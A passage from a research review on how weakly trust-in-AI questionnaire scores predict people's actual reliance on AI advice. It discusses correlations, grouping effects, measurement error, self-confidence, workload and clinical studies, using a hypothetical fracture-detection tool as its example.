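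A short questionnaire also suits tracking a group over time, provided the wording stays the same. The hospital could ask its clinicians one or three questions every week and give them a full questionnaire at the start and end of the trial, much as Hoffman and colleagues suggest. A sudden fall in the weekly average would be a reason to investigate.

A short form can't show why trust fell, though. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, the assistant that performed badly averaged 2.66 on the short form and the dishonest one 2.92, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recommend the S-TIAS for identifying what affects trust, which it can do in an experiment where they change one thing at a time. A hospital with an average of 2.8 would not know whether its clinicians had seen the tool miss fractures or suspected its maker of inflating the number of follow-up scans.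 It might need to retrain the tool in the first case and find another supplier in the second. The average of all twelve items would not identify the cause either (3.45 and 3.19 for the same two assistants), but the hospital could look separately at the answers on deception, integrity and reliability.

A short form is also not enough to clear a tool for use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, considers the S-TIAS useful for research on calibration but warns that a score alone can't establish good judgment. Good judgment also depends on whether people's trust changes with evidence of how the system performs, and whether their actions match the risk. McGrath and colleagues tested the short form only on descriptions of a phone-plan assistant, where the worst outcome was six months on a bad contract. If clinicians give an average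 score of 6 out of 7 to a tool that checks for broken necks, they may have good reason to trust it, or they may not yet have seen it miss a fracture.

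## How well do trust scores predict whether people follow an AI's advice?

Trust scores usually predict people's behaviour only weakly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence, their term for using a system or acting on its recommendations. They found that the correlation between the two across people was, on average, "quite low". These correlations with behaviour are much lower than the correlations with intentions that McGrath and colleagues reported.

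*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports figures from an earlier version of the review. Patton's search found 14 articles, ten of which provided 25 correlations between trust and behaviour. The weighted mean correlation was 0.15. Squaring it shows that trust explained about 2% of the variance in people's behaviour.

Those correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight of the 25 are negative. Both extremes come from small samples. Muir and Moray's 0.71 is from an experiment with only six operators, so its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) is wide, from −0.24 to 0.97. The −0.23 is from 18 operators in a study by Lee and Moray. John Lee's much stronger results aren't directly comparable, because his models included other predictors besides trust.

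The average is also uncertain. Patton had to leave out many papers because they reported no summary statistics, and one study gave a figure only for its statistically significant correlation, which tends to raise an average. The review also covers automation in general, so the average may not hold for AI that gives advice.

Trust and behaviour are more closely related when the system changes. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings and dependence both rose in experiments that made automation more reliable, although trust ratings rose twice as fast. If the hospital installs a better version of its fracture tool, it can expect higher trust scores and more reliance, but reliance may not rise by as much. Scores are less useful for comparing two clinicians who use the same version. With a correlation of 0.15, the clinician with the higher trust score would rely on the tool more in only about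 55 of 100 such pairs.

Trust was more closely related to how much people watched a system. The mean correlation in two studies was −0.31, so people with more trust tended to watch less, but only 41 people took part. Patton left out another study, in which people had to make an effort to see extra information and those with more trust did so more often.

### A scale designed for health advice

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, by Kopka and colleagues, describes a validation study that recorded a decision as well as trust scores. The researchers wanted to measure trust in one piece of advice because they thought most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness.

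The researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, write 60 candidate statements. Software that compares the meanings of sentences then removed near-duplicates and statements that didn't group consistently with the others, leaving 28. Ten experts rated how relevant these were, and the researchers kept the ten statements that at least nine experts considered relevant. Thirty lay people confirmed that the remaining statements were clear.

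The finished scale has five items on trust and five on distrust, covering beliefs and feelings. One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". The short form has two trust items and two distrust items, with one belief and one feeling in each pair.

For the main test, 385 adults in the United Kingdom each read one of 27 descriptions of real patients and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor within days, and waiting for the problem to get better by itself. They then read advice generated by another OpenAI model, o3, and chose again. For 239 of them, the AI recommended what they had already chosen, so there was no way to tell whether the advice influenced them. The other 146 had first chosen something different from the AI's recommendation, and Kopka and colleagues counted a switch to the AI's choice as reliance.

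| Score | Correlation with following the advice | 95% confidence interval | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, five trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 12% |
| TAIGHA-S, two trust items | 0.35 | Not reported | 12% |
| TAIGHA, five distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 | 4% |
| TAIGHA-S, two distrust items | −0.14 | Not reported | 2% |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 6% |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 | 0.5% |

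A trust score that explains only 12% of the variance can still correspond to a visible difference between groups. Suppose half of all people follow the advice and trust scores are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.35, about 64% of people with above-median trust scores would follow it, compared with 36% of those below the median. With the Jian scale's correlation of 0.24, the figures would be 60% and 40%. A hospital could see this difference in a large survey, but it would often be wrong if it used the scores to predict which individuals will follow the tool's advice.

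The short form's two trust items predicted whether people followed the AI's advice as well as all five did, although the five were very repetitive, correlating with one another at 0.75 on average. People's general propensity to trust technology barely predicted whether they followed the advice.

Kopka and colleagues conclude that the new scale is more strongly associated with reliance than the Jian scale, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The confidence intervals, 0.20 to 0.49 for the new scale and 0.09 to 0.39 for the Jian scale, overlap over most of their length. Because the same people answered both questionnaires, this overlap alone doesn't show whether the scales differ. A test that accounts for the correlation of 0.67 between the scales gives a p-value of about 0.09, which means that if both scales predicted reliance equally well, a gap at least this large would occur by chance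 in about one in eleven studies.

The researchers attribute the difference to theory, since their items concern the user's own beliefs and feelings, while most of the Jian items concern qualities of the system. A simpler explanation is that the new items are about following the particular advice people had just read. Participants also answered them after making their second choice. Someone who has just switched to the AI's recommendation has a reason to report feeling comfortable about following it, so the decision may have influenced the answers and produced some of the correlation. The 0.35 correlation therefore doesn't show how well scores collected beforehand would predict decisions.

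Scharowski and colleagues had proposed testing whether distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. In these results, it did not. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.79, and among people with equal trust scores, the estimated correlation between distrust and following the advice was about 0.15. One would expect a negative correlation, and this one is small enough to be due to chance. The distrust items added little information about who would follow the advice, though they may still be useful for other purposes.

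### Which decisions does trust predict?

How well trust scores predict whether people follow an AI's advice can depend on which part of a decision researchers look at. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants saw pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, and it identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 people, who rated their trust in the AI's suggestions on a single five-point item after each block of questions.

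People with higher trust were more likely to remove the wrong ingredient when the AI suggested it, but not significantly more likely to follow its suggestion when it was right. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement, trust had no significant correlation with following the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Following it completely meant matching two choices from lists of about ten ingredients. Depending on how the AI presented its advice, people matched both choices for 26% to 30% of the wrong suggestions, and matched the ingredient to remove for 48% to 64%.

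A hospital could get equally mixed results. Trust scores might predict whether clinicians accept the fracture tool's claim that a bone is broken, but not whether they order the treatment it proposes. If the scores predict only whether clinicians accept wrong claims, a high average would suggest that clinicians are likely to accept the tool's mistakes.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, separated two responses to an alarm system. Researchers in this field use "compliance" to mean acting when the system raises an alarm, and "reliance", in a narrow sense, to mean holding back when it signals that all is well. Eighty students judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. The system showed a green cue to recommend passing a product and a red cue to recommend removing it. The cues were right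 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others.

The students rated their trust on one five-point question after 80 practice trials and then made 200 decisions, so the study could test whether trust predicted later behavior. Wiczorek and Meyer found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance in the narrow sense, which means trust explained about 10% of the variance in reliance. They found no correlation between trust and compliance. In the hospital, this would mean that clinicians who trusted the fracture tool more were more willing to send a patient home when it found nothing, but no more willing to act when it flagged a fracture.

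However, the contrast between reliance and compliance is weaker than it looks. With 80 people, a correlation below about 0.22 would not be statistically significant, so the two true correlations could be fairly close. The 0.31 correlation also combines users of a good system with users of a poor one. Students with the better system trusted it more (3.35 against 2.53) and relied on it more, and this difference between the groups accounts for most of the correlation. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.1 among students who used the same system. In a hospital where all clinicians use one tool, the correlation is likely to be closer to 0.1 than to 0.31.

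The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.57 that Irons and colleagues found, because they pooled three groups that differed in both trust and acceptance.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, and at the end they completed a ten-item trust questionnaire. Trust scores correlated at 0.425 with how often participants had used the AI's verdict, so they explained 18% of the variance in use.

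But Warren and colleagues also report correlations between trust and agreement with the AI for each of three groups given different explanations, and all three are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures and the overall correlation of 0.425 can't all be right. The groups had similar average trust and used the verdicts about equally often, so the overall correlation should be close to the correlations within the groups. A mistake in the signs wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because groups with such similar averages and correlations of 0.35 or less can't combine to give 0.425. The negative figures may belong to another analysis, since their mean is −0.29, the same as the overall correlation the researchers report between trust and use of the underlying evidence.

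*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the same figures, including the negative ones, but treats the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". That description fits four of the ten items, which ask whether people would depend on the AI's information or use it. On this reading, 0.425 is less impressive, because it means that how ready people said they were to rely on the AI was only moderately related to how often they had relied on it in the previous half hour.

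A broad trust score may also contain parts that don't predict behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, participants decided whether to approve or reject something before and after talking to the AI. Of the several dimensions of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted their later decision, and it was a weaker predictor than the view they held before the conversation (standardised coefficients of 0.209 and 0.479). Averaging competence with the other dimensions would probably have weakened the prediction.

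### Correlations of 0.80 to 0.95

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports far higher correlations. Sixty lay people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, each with a simulated AI. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before starting the next problem.

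The researchers looked at problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. They grouped these decisions by the trust level the person had last reported and calculated how often people at each level switched to the AI's answer. Trust and the switching rate correlated at 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task. These correlations are between averages, with each trust level counted as one data point (weighted by the number of decisions), so they don't show how much people at the same level differed.

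Grouping can turn a weak correlation into a nearly perfect one. Take 1,000 decisions, half of which follow the AI's advice, and suppose that trust correlates with following it at 0.25. If a researcher sorts the decisions by trust into five groups of 200, the expected rates of following the advice are:

| Trust | Expected share that follow the advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 33% |
| Second fifth | 43% |
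| Middle fifth | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 57% |
| Highest fifth | 67% |

The rates rise steadily, so they correlate almost perfectly with trust. But a third of the decisions in the highest group still go against the AI, and a third of those in the lowest group follow it. Averaging removes this individual variation. The correlation between the group averages is approximately

R = √[ r²·B / (r²·B + (1 − r²)/n) ]

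where r is the individual correlation, n is the number of decisions in each group, and B is the share of the variance in trust that lies between the groups, which is about 0.90 for five equal groups and normally distributed scores. With r = 0.25 and n = 200, the top of the fraction is 0.0625 × 0.90 = 0.056, and chance adds 0.9375 / 200 = 0.005 to the bottom. R is then √(0.056 / 0.061), or about 0.96. Trust explains 6% of the variance in individual decisions but 92% of the variance in the averages.

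The same formula gives a rough estimate of the individual correlations behind Srinivasan and Thomason's results. Judging by their accuracy and the AI's, the 30 lay people, with 29 usable problems each, would have disagreed with the AI about 370 times. If their decisions in those cases had been spread evenly over the 11 trust levels, individual correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5 would have produced grouped correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. They were not spread evenly, so this is only an approximation, but it suggests that the study's results are much closer to those of the other studies than the grouped correlations alone would suggest.

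Its results for doctors are easier to interpret. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These differences are large and matter for patients. But even when their trust was high, doctors rejected about three out of four wrong diagnoses, so the trust rating alone could not have predicted that a particular doctor would accept a particular wrong diagnosis.

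The study has an advantage over most of the others because participants rated their trust repeatedly, each time just before the next decision, so the ratings could reflect changes in one person's trust as well as differences between people. The grouped analysis mixes the two, though. As Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, a person whose trust is generally low contributes more low-trust decisions than others. To learn whether a clinician follows the tool more on days when she trusts it more, a hospital would have to compare her own decisions on high-trust and low-trust days.

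### Is one decision too noisy a test?

The low correlations may be partly due to how behaviour was measured. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. In the TAIGHA study, each person made a single decision about one of 27 cases. Someone who usually follows health advice might have rejected it this time because the case resembled a cousin's illness. Kopka and colleagues suggest that their simple measure of reliance partly explains the modest correlation, since it doesn't capture people who check the advice elsewhere or adopt only some of it.

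A yes-or-no outcome also limits how high the correlation can be. If half of people follow the advice and trust scores are normally distributed, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.80, even if everyone with above-average trust follows the advice and everyone else rejects it.

Psychologists have a standard formula for estimating what a correlation would be if both measures were free of random error:

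corrected r = r / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour)

Reliability here means the share of the variance that isn't random error. For the Jian scale, 0.95 is a reasonable value, as McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.95. Nobody can calculate the reliability of a single decision from that decision alone, so a researcher has to assume a value. With 0.60, the Jian scale's correlation becomes

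0.24 / √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.755 = 0.32

The variance explained rises from 6% to 10%. The result depends heavily on the assumption, as the figures for other values show:

| Assumed reliability of the decision | Jian scale (observed 0.24) | TAIGHA trust items (observed 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

A reliability of 0.60 for one decision is probably an overestimate. It would mean that whether a person follows the advice in one case correlates at 0.60 with whether she follows it in another. If the real value is 0.20, a study with one decision per person would find only a modest correlation, even if the attitude that the TAIGHA scale measures predicted people's usual behaviour very well.

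Researchers can check whether noise in the behaviour is the main reason for the low correlations by recording more decisions per person. The reliability of an average over several decisions follows the same formula as alpha, with decisions in place of items. If single decisions correlate with each other at 0.20, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of 200 has a reliability of 0.98. If noise were the main reason, studies with many decisions per person should therefore find much higher correlations between trust scores and behaviour.

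The fact-checking study partly fits this prediction, with eight decisions per person and an overall correlation of 0.425. But the alarm study had 200 decisions per person, and its correlation was 0.31 even with two different systems pooled. Its single trust question was probably less reliable than a full scale. If that question had a reliability of only 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 0.31 / √(0.50 × 0.98), or 0.44, which still leaves about 80% of the variance in behaviour unexplained. Noise therefore explains part of the gap but not most of it.

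The correction also assumes that the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. That's doubtful when people rate their trust immediately after deciding, because unusually persuasive advice could raise both their trust score and the chance that they follow the advice. In that case the observed correlation would already be too high, and the correction would inflate it further.

Whether to correct the correlation for measurement error depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know how closely the attitude of trust is tied to a general tendency to follow advice should correct for errors in both measures. A hospital that wants to predict how often a clinician will follow the fracture tool over a month can correct only for the noise in a single decision, because it has to use her actual trust score, errors included. With the same assumed reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation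 is 0.24 / √0.60, or 0.31. To predict what she will do with the next X-ray, the hospital should use the uncorrected 0.24.

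## Why do trust and reliance come apart?

Measurement error explains only part of the weak link between trust scores and behaviour. We would expect much of the rest if trust is only one of several things that affect what people do. In an early review, *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley also listed workload and risk. They warned that these factors interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use a machine.

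### The steps from system to decision

The table uses the fracture tool as an example of Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour, and marks where other influences enter the chain. This report adds social penalties, liability and workplace rules to the influences Lee and See name.

| Step | Example | What else enters here |
|---|---|---|
| System | The tool reads X-rays and makes some errors | Conditions of use, maintenance |
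| Perceived trustworthiness | The clinician thinks the tool is accurate | Reputation, gossip, the look of the screen |
| Trust | She expects it to help her with hard cases | Propensity to trust |
| Intention | She decides to follow it on this X-ray | Self-confidence, perceived risk, workload, effort, social cost, liability |
| Reliance | She changes her diagnosis to match the tool's | Lack of time, set-up errors, workplace rules |

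A trust questionnaire measures the middle of this chain, so two people with the same score can still act differently if other factors influence them at later steps. Reliance also affects later trust. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller can't see whether it has improved, so her trust may not recover even if it has.

Experiments support self-confidence and workload as reasons why trust and reliance differ. The evidence is more mixed for risk, failures and case-by-case decisions. The evidence for negative social consequences comes from interviews, and the case for workplace rules and liability rests mainly on argument.

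### Confidence in oneself

In 1994, Lee and Moray reported that operators of a simulated plant weighed trust against self-confidence, as the two researchers had expected. The operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control in the opposite case. Lee and See also cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

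Patton tested the idea in three experiments. In the third, 86 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of the other ships was following them. An imperfect aid highlighted suspicious ships. After practising with and without the aid, participants chose on each trial whether to switch it on.

| Other ships on screen | Correct answers | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence | Trials with the aid on |
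|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 3.20 | 3.31 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 3.21 to 3.34 | 2.31 to 2.43 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 3.49 | 2.17 | 83% |

People trusted the aid about as much with 15 ships as with 2, but with 15 they had much less self-confidence and used the aid far more. Overall, use of the aid correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence, and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. Even trust minus self-confidence explains only about 10% of the variance in use. The number of ships also predicted use after Patton accounted for self-confidence, so task difficulty seems to affect use separately from self-confidence.

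Patton's first experiment suggests trust may work partly as a threshold. About 150 students dispatched trucks and matched packages, and twice chose whether to have an automatic alert. Those who never chose it trusted it least, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. By contrast, students' self-confidence was lower the more often they chose the alert.

However, participants in these experiments rated their trust and self-confidence after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings. Patton also notes that Wiczorek and Meyer found in their alarm study that reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence. The alarm system was always on, so self-confidence may matter more when people decide whether to use a tool at all than when they decide whether to accept advice it has already given.

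People can also misjudge their own accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers calculated the average gap between each person's stated confidence and their accuracy. Someone who was 80% sure on average but right 60% of the time would have a gap of about 20 points. People with larger gaps tended to show more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34).

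These correlations may partly reflect skill. The researchers counted wrong final answers as misplaced reliance, and people who are bad at guessing incomes will give more wrong answers and probably have larger gaps too. A later experiment by the same team is better evidence because it changed people's self-confidence. Helping participants judge their own accuracy reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

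### Risk and failures

Trust and reliance could differ if risk made people more careful without changing their trust ratings. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, looked for such differences among 40 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway, and drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

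The first drive took place in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. Trust and reliance both fell. Average trust dropped from 5.72 to 3.77, the number of times drivers took over rose from 1.32 to 3.32, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

The swerves made the drive riskier but also gave drivers information about the car's performance, so it is hard to say which caused the drop in trust. Risk alone might have changed drivers' behaviour more than their trust ratings. Ebinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of decision aids in which people's trust under risk did not match how much they checked the aid's output.

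Ratings and behaviour did differ somewhat after failures. In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Among the 20 drivers who experienced this early on, trust fell immediately and recovered gradually. They also watched the road more, but this soon faded. From a trust rating taken during the recovery, someone might therefore conclude that drivers were being more careful than they were. The researchers could not tell whether attitude and behaviour really differed, because they had measured trust at set moments but averaged attention over whole minutes, which may have hidden a gradual change in attention.

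Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, report a clearer difference between the two kinds of measure in another driving simulator. Drivers with an active role showed less trust than those with a passive one, whereas earlier research had found similar trust ratings for two comparable levels of automation. This comparison is partly between different studies, so differences in their design could also have contributed to the contrast.

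### One rating, many decisions

People decide case by case whether to rely on a system, so even an accurate trust rating can be a poor guide to what they do next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people can have the same level of trust at one moment even though their trust is changing in different ways. For example, two clinicians might both rate their trust in a tool at 4, one up from 2 after a run of good readings and the other down from 5 after an obvious error. They may well treat the next reading differently.

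Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether trust and behaviour follow changes in a system's accuracy. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's answer, and then made a final choice. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

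Trust did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it got better and less often as it got worse. The changes were small, about 2 and 3 percentage points per block of 50 trials. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

Participants rated their trust every ten trials, so the ratings did not miss a change merely because they came too late. A possible explanation is that people were responding to their own doubts about particular images. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time, and she switches in 30% of disagreements when her first answer was right and in 50% when it was wrong, because she tends to be less sure of wrong answers. With an aid that is right half the time, 70% of disagreements occur when she was right, so her overall switching rate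 is

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 50% = 36%

With a perfect aid, she is wrong whenever they disagree, and the rate rises by 14 points to 50%, even though she has not noticed any improvement in the aid and has no reason to trust it more. Holland and colleagues did not ask how sure people were about each image, so their data can't confirm this.

The accuracy of people's final answers followed the aid's accuracy more clearly, but this is weaker evidence that they changed how much they relied on it. If a person's first answers have accuracy a, the aid has accuracy p, their errors are unrelated, and the person switches in a fixed share s of disagreements, then

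final accuracy = a + s × (p − a)

With a = 0.70 and s = 0.40, final accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.82 as the aid's accuracy rises from 0.50 to 1, even though the person's behaviour does not change.

### Using a tool without trusting it

People may also rely on a tool they distrust because it is quick, available or private. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about AI and human help. During the interviews, the students compared AI and human explanations of electrical engineering, some of them incorrect, first without source labels and then with labels that were sometimes swapped.

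The students trusted teaching assistants to know the subject but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They expected AI to make mistakes, yet used it often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Pal and colleagues conclude that making AI more accurate or better at explaining itself may not change how much students use it.

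This is a plausible account of why people act against their trust, but it is based on what eight students said about their habits. The researchers had no record of how often the students used AI or accepted its answers. Frequent use also doesn't necessarily mean reliance. One student mentioned checking AI's answers in private, and a student who checks everything may use AI daily but rarely act on a wrong answer. Similarly, a junior doctor might consult the fracture tool at night to avoid waking a senior colleague, but still look closely at the X-ray before accepting the tool's reading.

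### Workload, time and rules

High workload can make people accept help whatever they think of it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators manage four tasks at once in four short simulations. They could hand any task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

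Aviators who followed a prompt reported a higher average workload (20.8) than those who ignored one (15.9). Without a prompt, the aviators handed resource management to automation in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their scores on the Jian scale, which they completed after each simulation, did not predict their use of automation. But with only 17 people, a correlation between average trust and average use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

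People also have less time to check a machine when they have other tasks. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several tasks often missed failures of a highly reliable automated system, whereas people who only had to monitor the system detected almost all of them. Experienced pilots with several tasks often missed failures too. Someone may therefore seem to trust a system completely because she is too busy to watch it.

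Pal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people under time pressure relied on AI without trusting it. They also cite work in legal and organisational settings, where reliance varied more with social accountability than with measured trust. A workplace rule can also remove the choice of whether to rely on AI. If a hospital requires clinicians to order a scan whenever the fracture tool flags an injury, the number of scans will be a poor measure of their trust.

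Liability could make people rely on a tool more or less than they trust it. A clinician might follow a tool she distrusts because she would have to justify overriding it, or ignore one she trusts because she alone would be responsible for a mistake. To test this, researchers would need to change who is responsible for an error while keeping the tool and its advice the same.

### When the gap is reasonable

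A clinician who can see an obvious break has little reason to spend a minute opening a fracture-detection tool, however much she trusts it. A gap between trust and reliance therefore does not necessarily mean that the user made a mistake or that the questionnaire is faulty.

Differences in skill can also justify different behaviour at the same level of trust. Suppose the tool is right about 92% of X-rays, and two clinicians who know this both rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. Working alone, one is right 97% of the time and the other 80%. If their errors are unrelated to the tool's, the chance that the better clinician is right when she and the tool disagree is

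(0.97 × 0.08) / (0.97 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.92) = 0.74

For her colleague, the same calculation gives 0.26. If they have no other information, and a missed fracture is as bad as a false alarm, the better clinician should keep her own diagnosis whenever she disagrees with the tool, and her colleague should always switch to the tool's, even though both have the same well-founded trust in it. If the hospital mistook the better clinician's low reliance for a lack of trust and persuaded her to follow the tool more often, her diagnoses would get worse.

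## What have trust questionnaires shown, and missed, in studies of high-stakes tools?

In a typical study of a medical AI tool, clinicians or people standing in for them judge written cases or archived images on a screen. They see the AI's advice, give a final answer and rate their trust, usually at the end. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models as diagnostic aids comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, not from consultations in progress. The trust questions can be as simple as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", one of the examples in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025).

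Some studies record only what people say they would do. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the output of three AI systems by how willing they would be to adopt it. The paper calls this "behavioral trust", but a ranking is a stated intention. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers how far they would rely on a dashboard or a chatbot for later decisions, and gave the answers the clearer label "intended reliance".

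Four recent experiments collected both trust ratings and decisions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) and *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested health professionals. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used the Hoffman scale with members of the public, and *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studied a warning system for drones.

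| Study | Participants | Task | Trust questionnaire | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | Accept or reject a language model's recommendations for 21 written cases | Three items after each case | 52% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant | Five-item scale after the task | 21% |
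| Bogani and colleagues | 705 members of the public | Classify ten emails or ten photographs of birds | Hoffman scale with three items reworded | 20% |
| Jackson and colleagues | 68 people | Prevent collisions between simulated drones | Jian and Chancey scales | 0% or 30% |

### People trust wrong advice less but still follow it

Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues accepted or rejected each recommendation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they would be to act on it. They learned whether the recommendation was right only after giving these ratings.

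Trust ratings were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for differences between people and cases. Average trust fell from about 5 in the first case to about 3.5 in the fifth, which had the first wrong recommendation, although nobody had yet told participants that anything was wrong. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted that recommendation. Over the whole experiment, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones.

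The ratings and the decisions agree better than these figures suggest. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience and a fairly easy case, the study's statistical model estimates an average trust of 4.8 for right advice and 4.0 for wrong advice. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, it isn't surprising that people accepted about half of the wrong recommendations. The questionnaire did detect the difference in quality, but a hospital that saw trust drop by three-quarters of a point would be unlikely to guess that people were accepting half of the wrong advice.

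The study has several limitations. The researchers recruited participants through a paid survey panel and did not check their licences, and most were nurses, who may not usually make such diagnoses alone. One of the three trust items was about acting on the advice, so the score partly measured intention. One group had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changes the result little, with participants accepting 52% of the wrong recommendations.

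According to Choudhury and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that many radiologists and less specialised physicians followed it repeatedly. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about different ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses, across all the kinds of explanation.

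### Higher trust cuts both ways

In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating on the same slider, and could then change their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was 80% accurate.

The dermatologists mostly stayed with their first answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. The scoring may exaggerate their reluctance, because a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on the slider for a malignant lesion still counted as wrong.

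People with higher trust scores corrected more of their own mistakes, but wrong advice also misled them more often. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in how often people adopted right advice and 21% of the variance in how often they resisted wrong advice. The accompanying test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, and the published percentages look like unsquared correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. Research on trust and behaviour generally finds similarly weak relationships.

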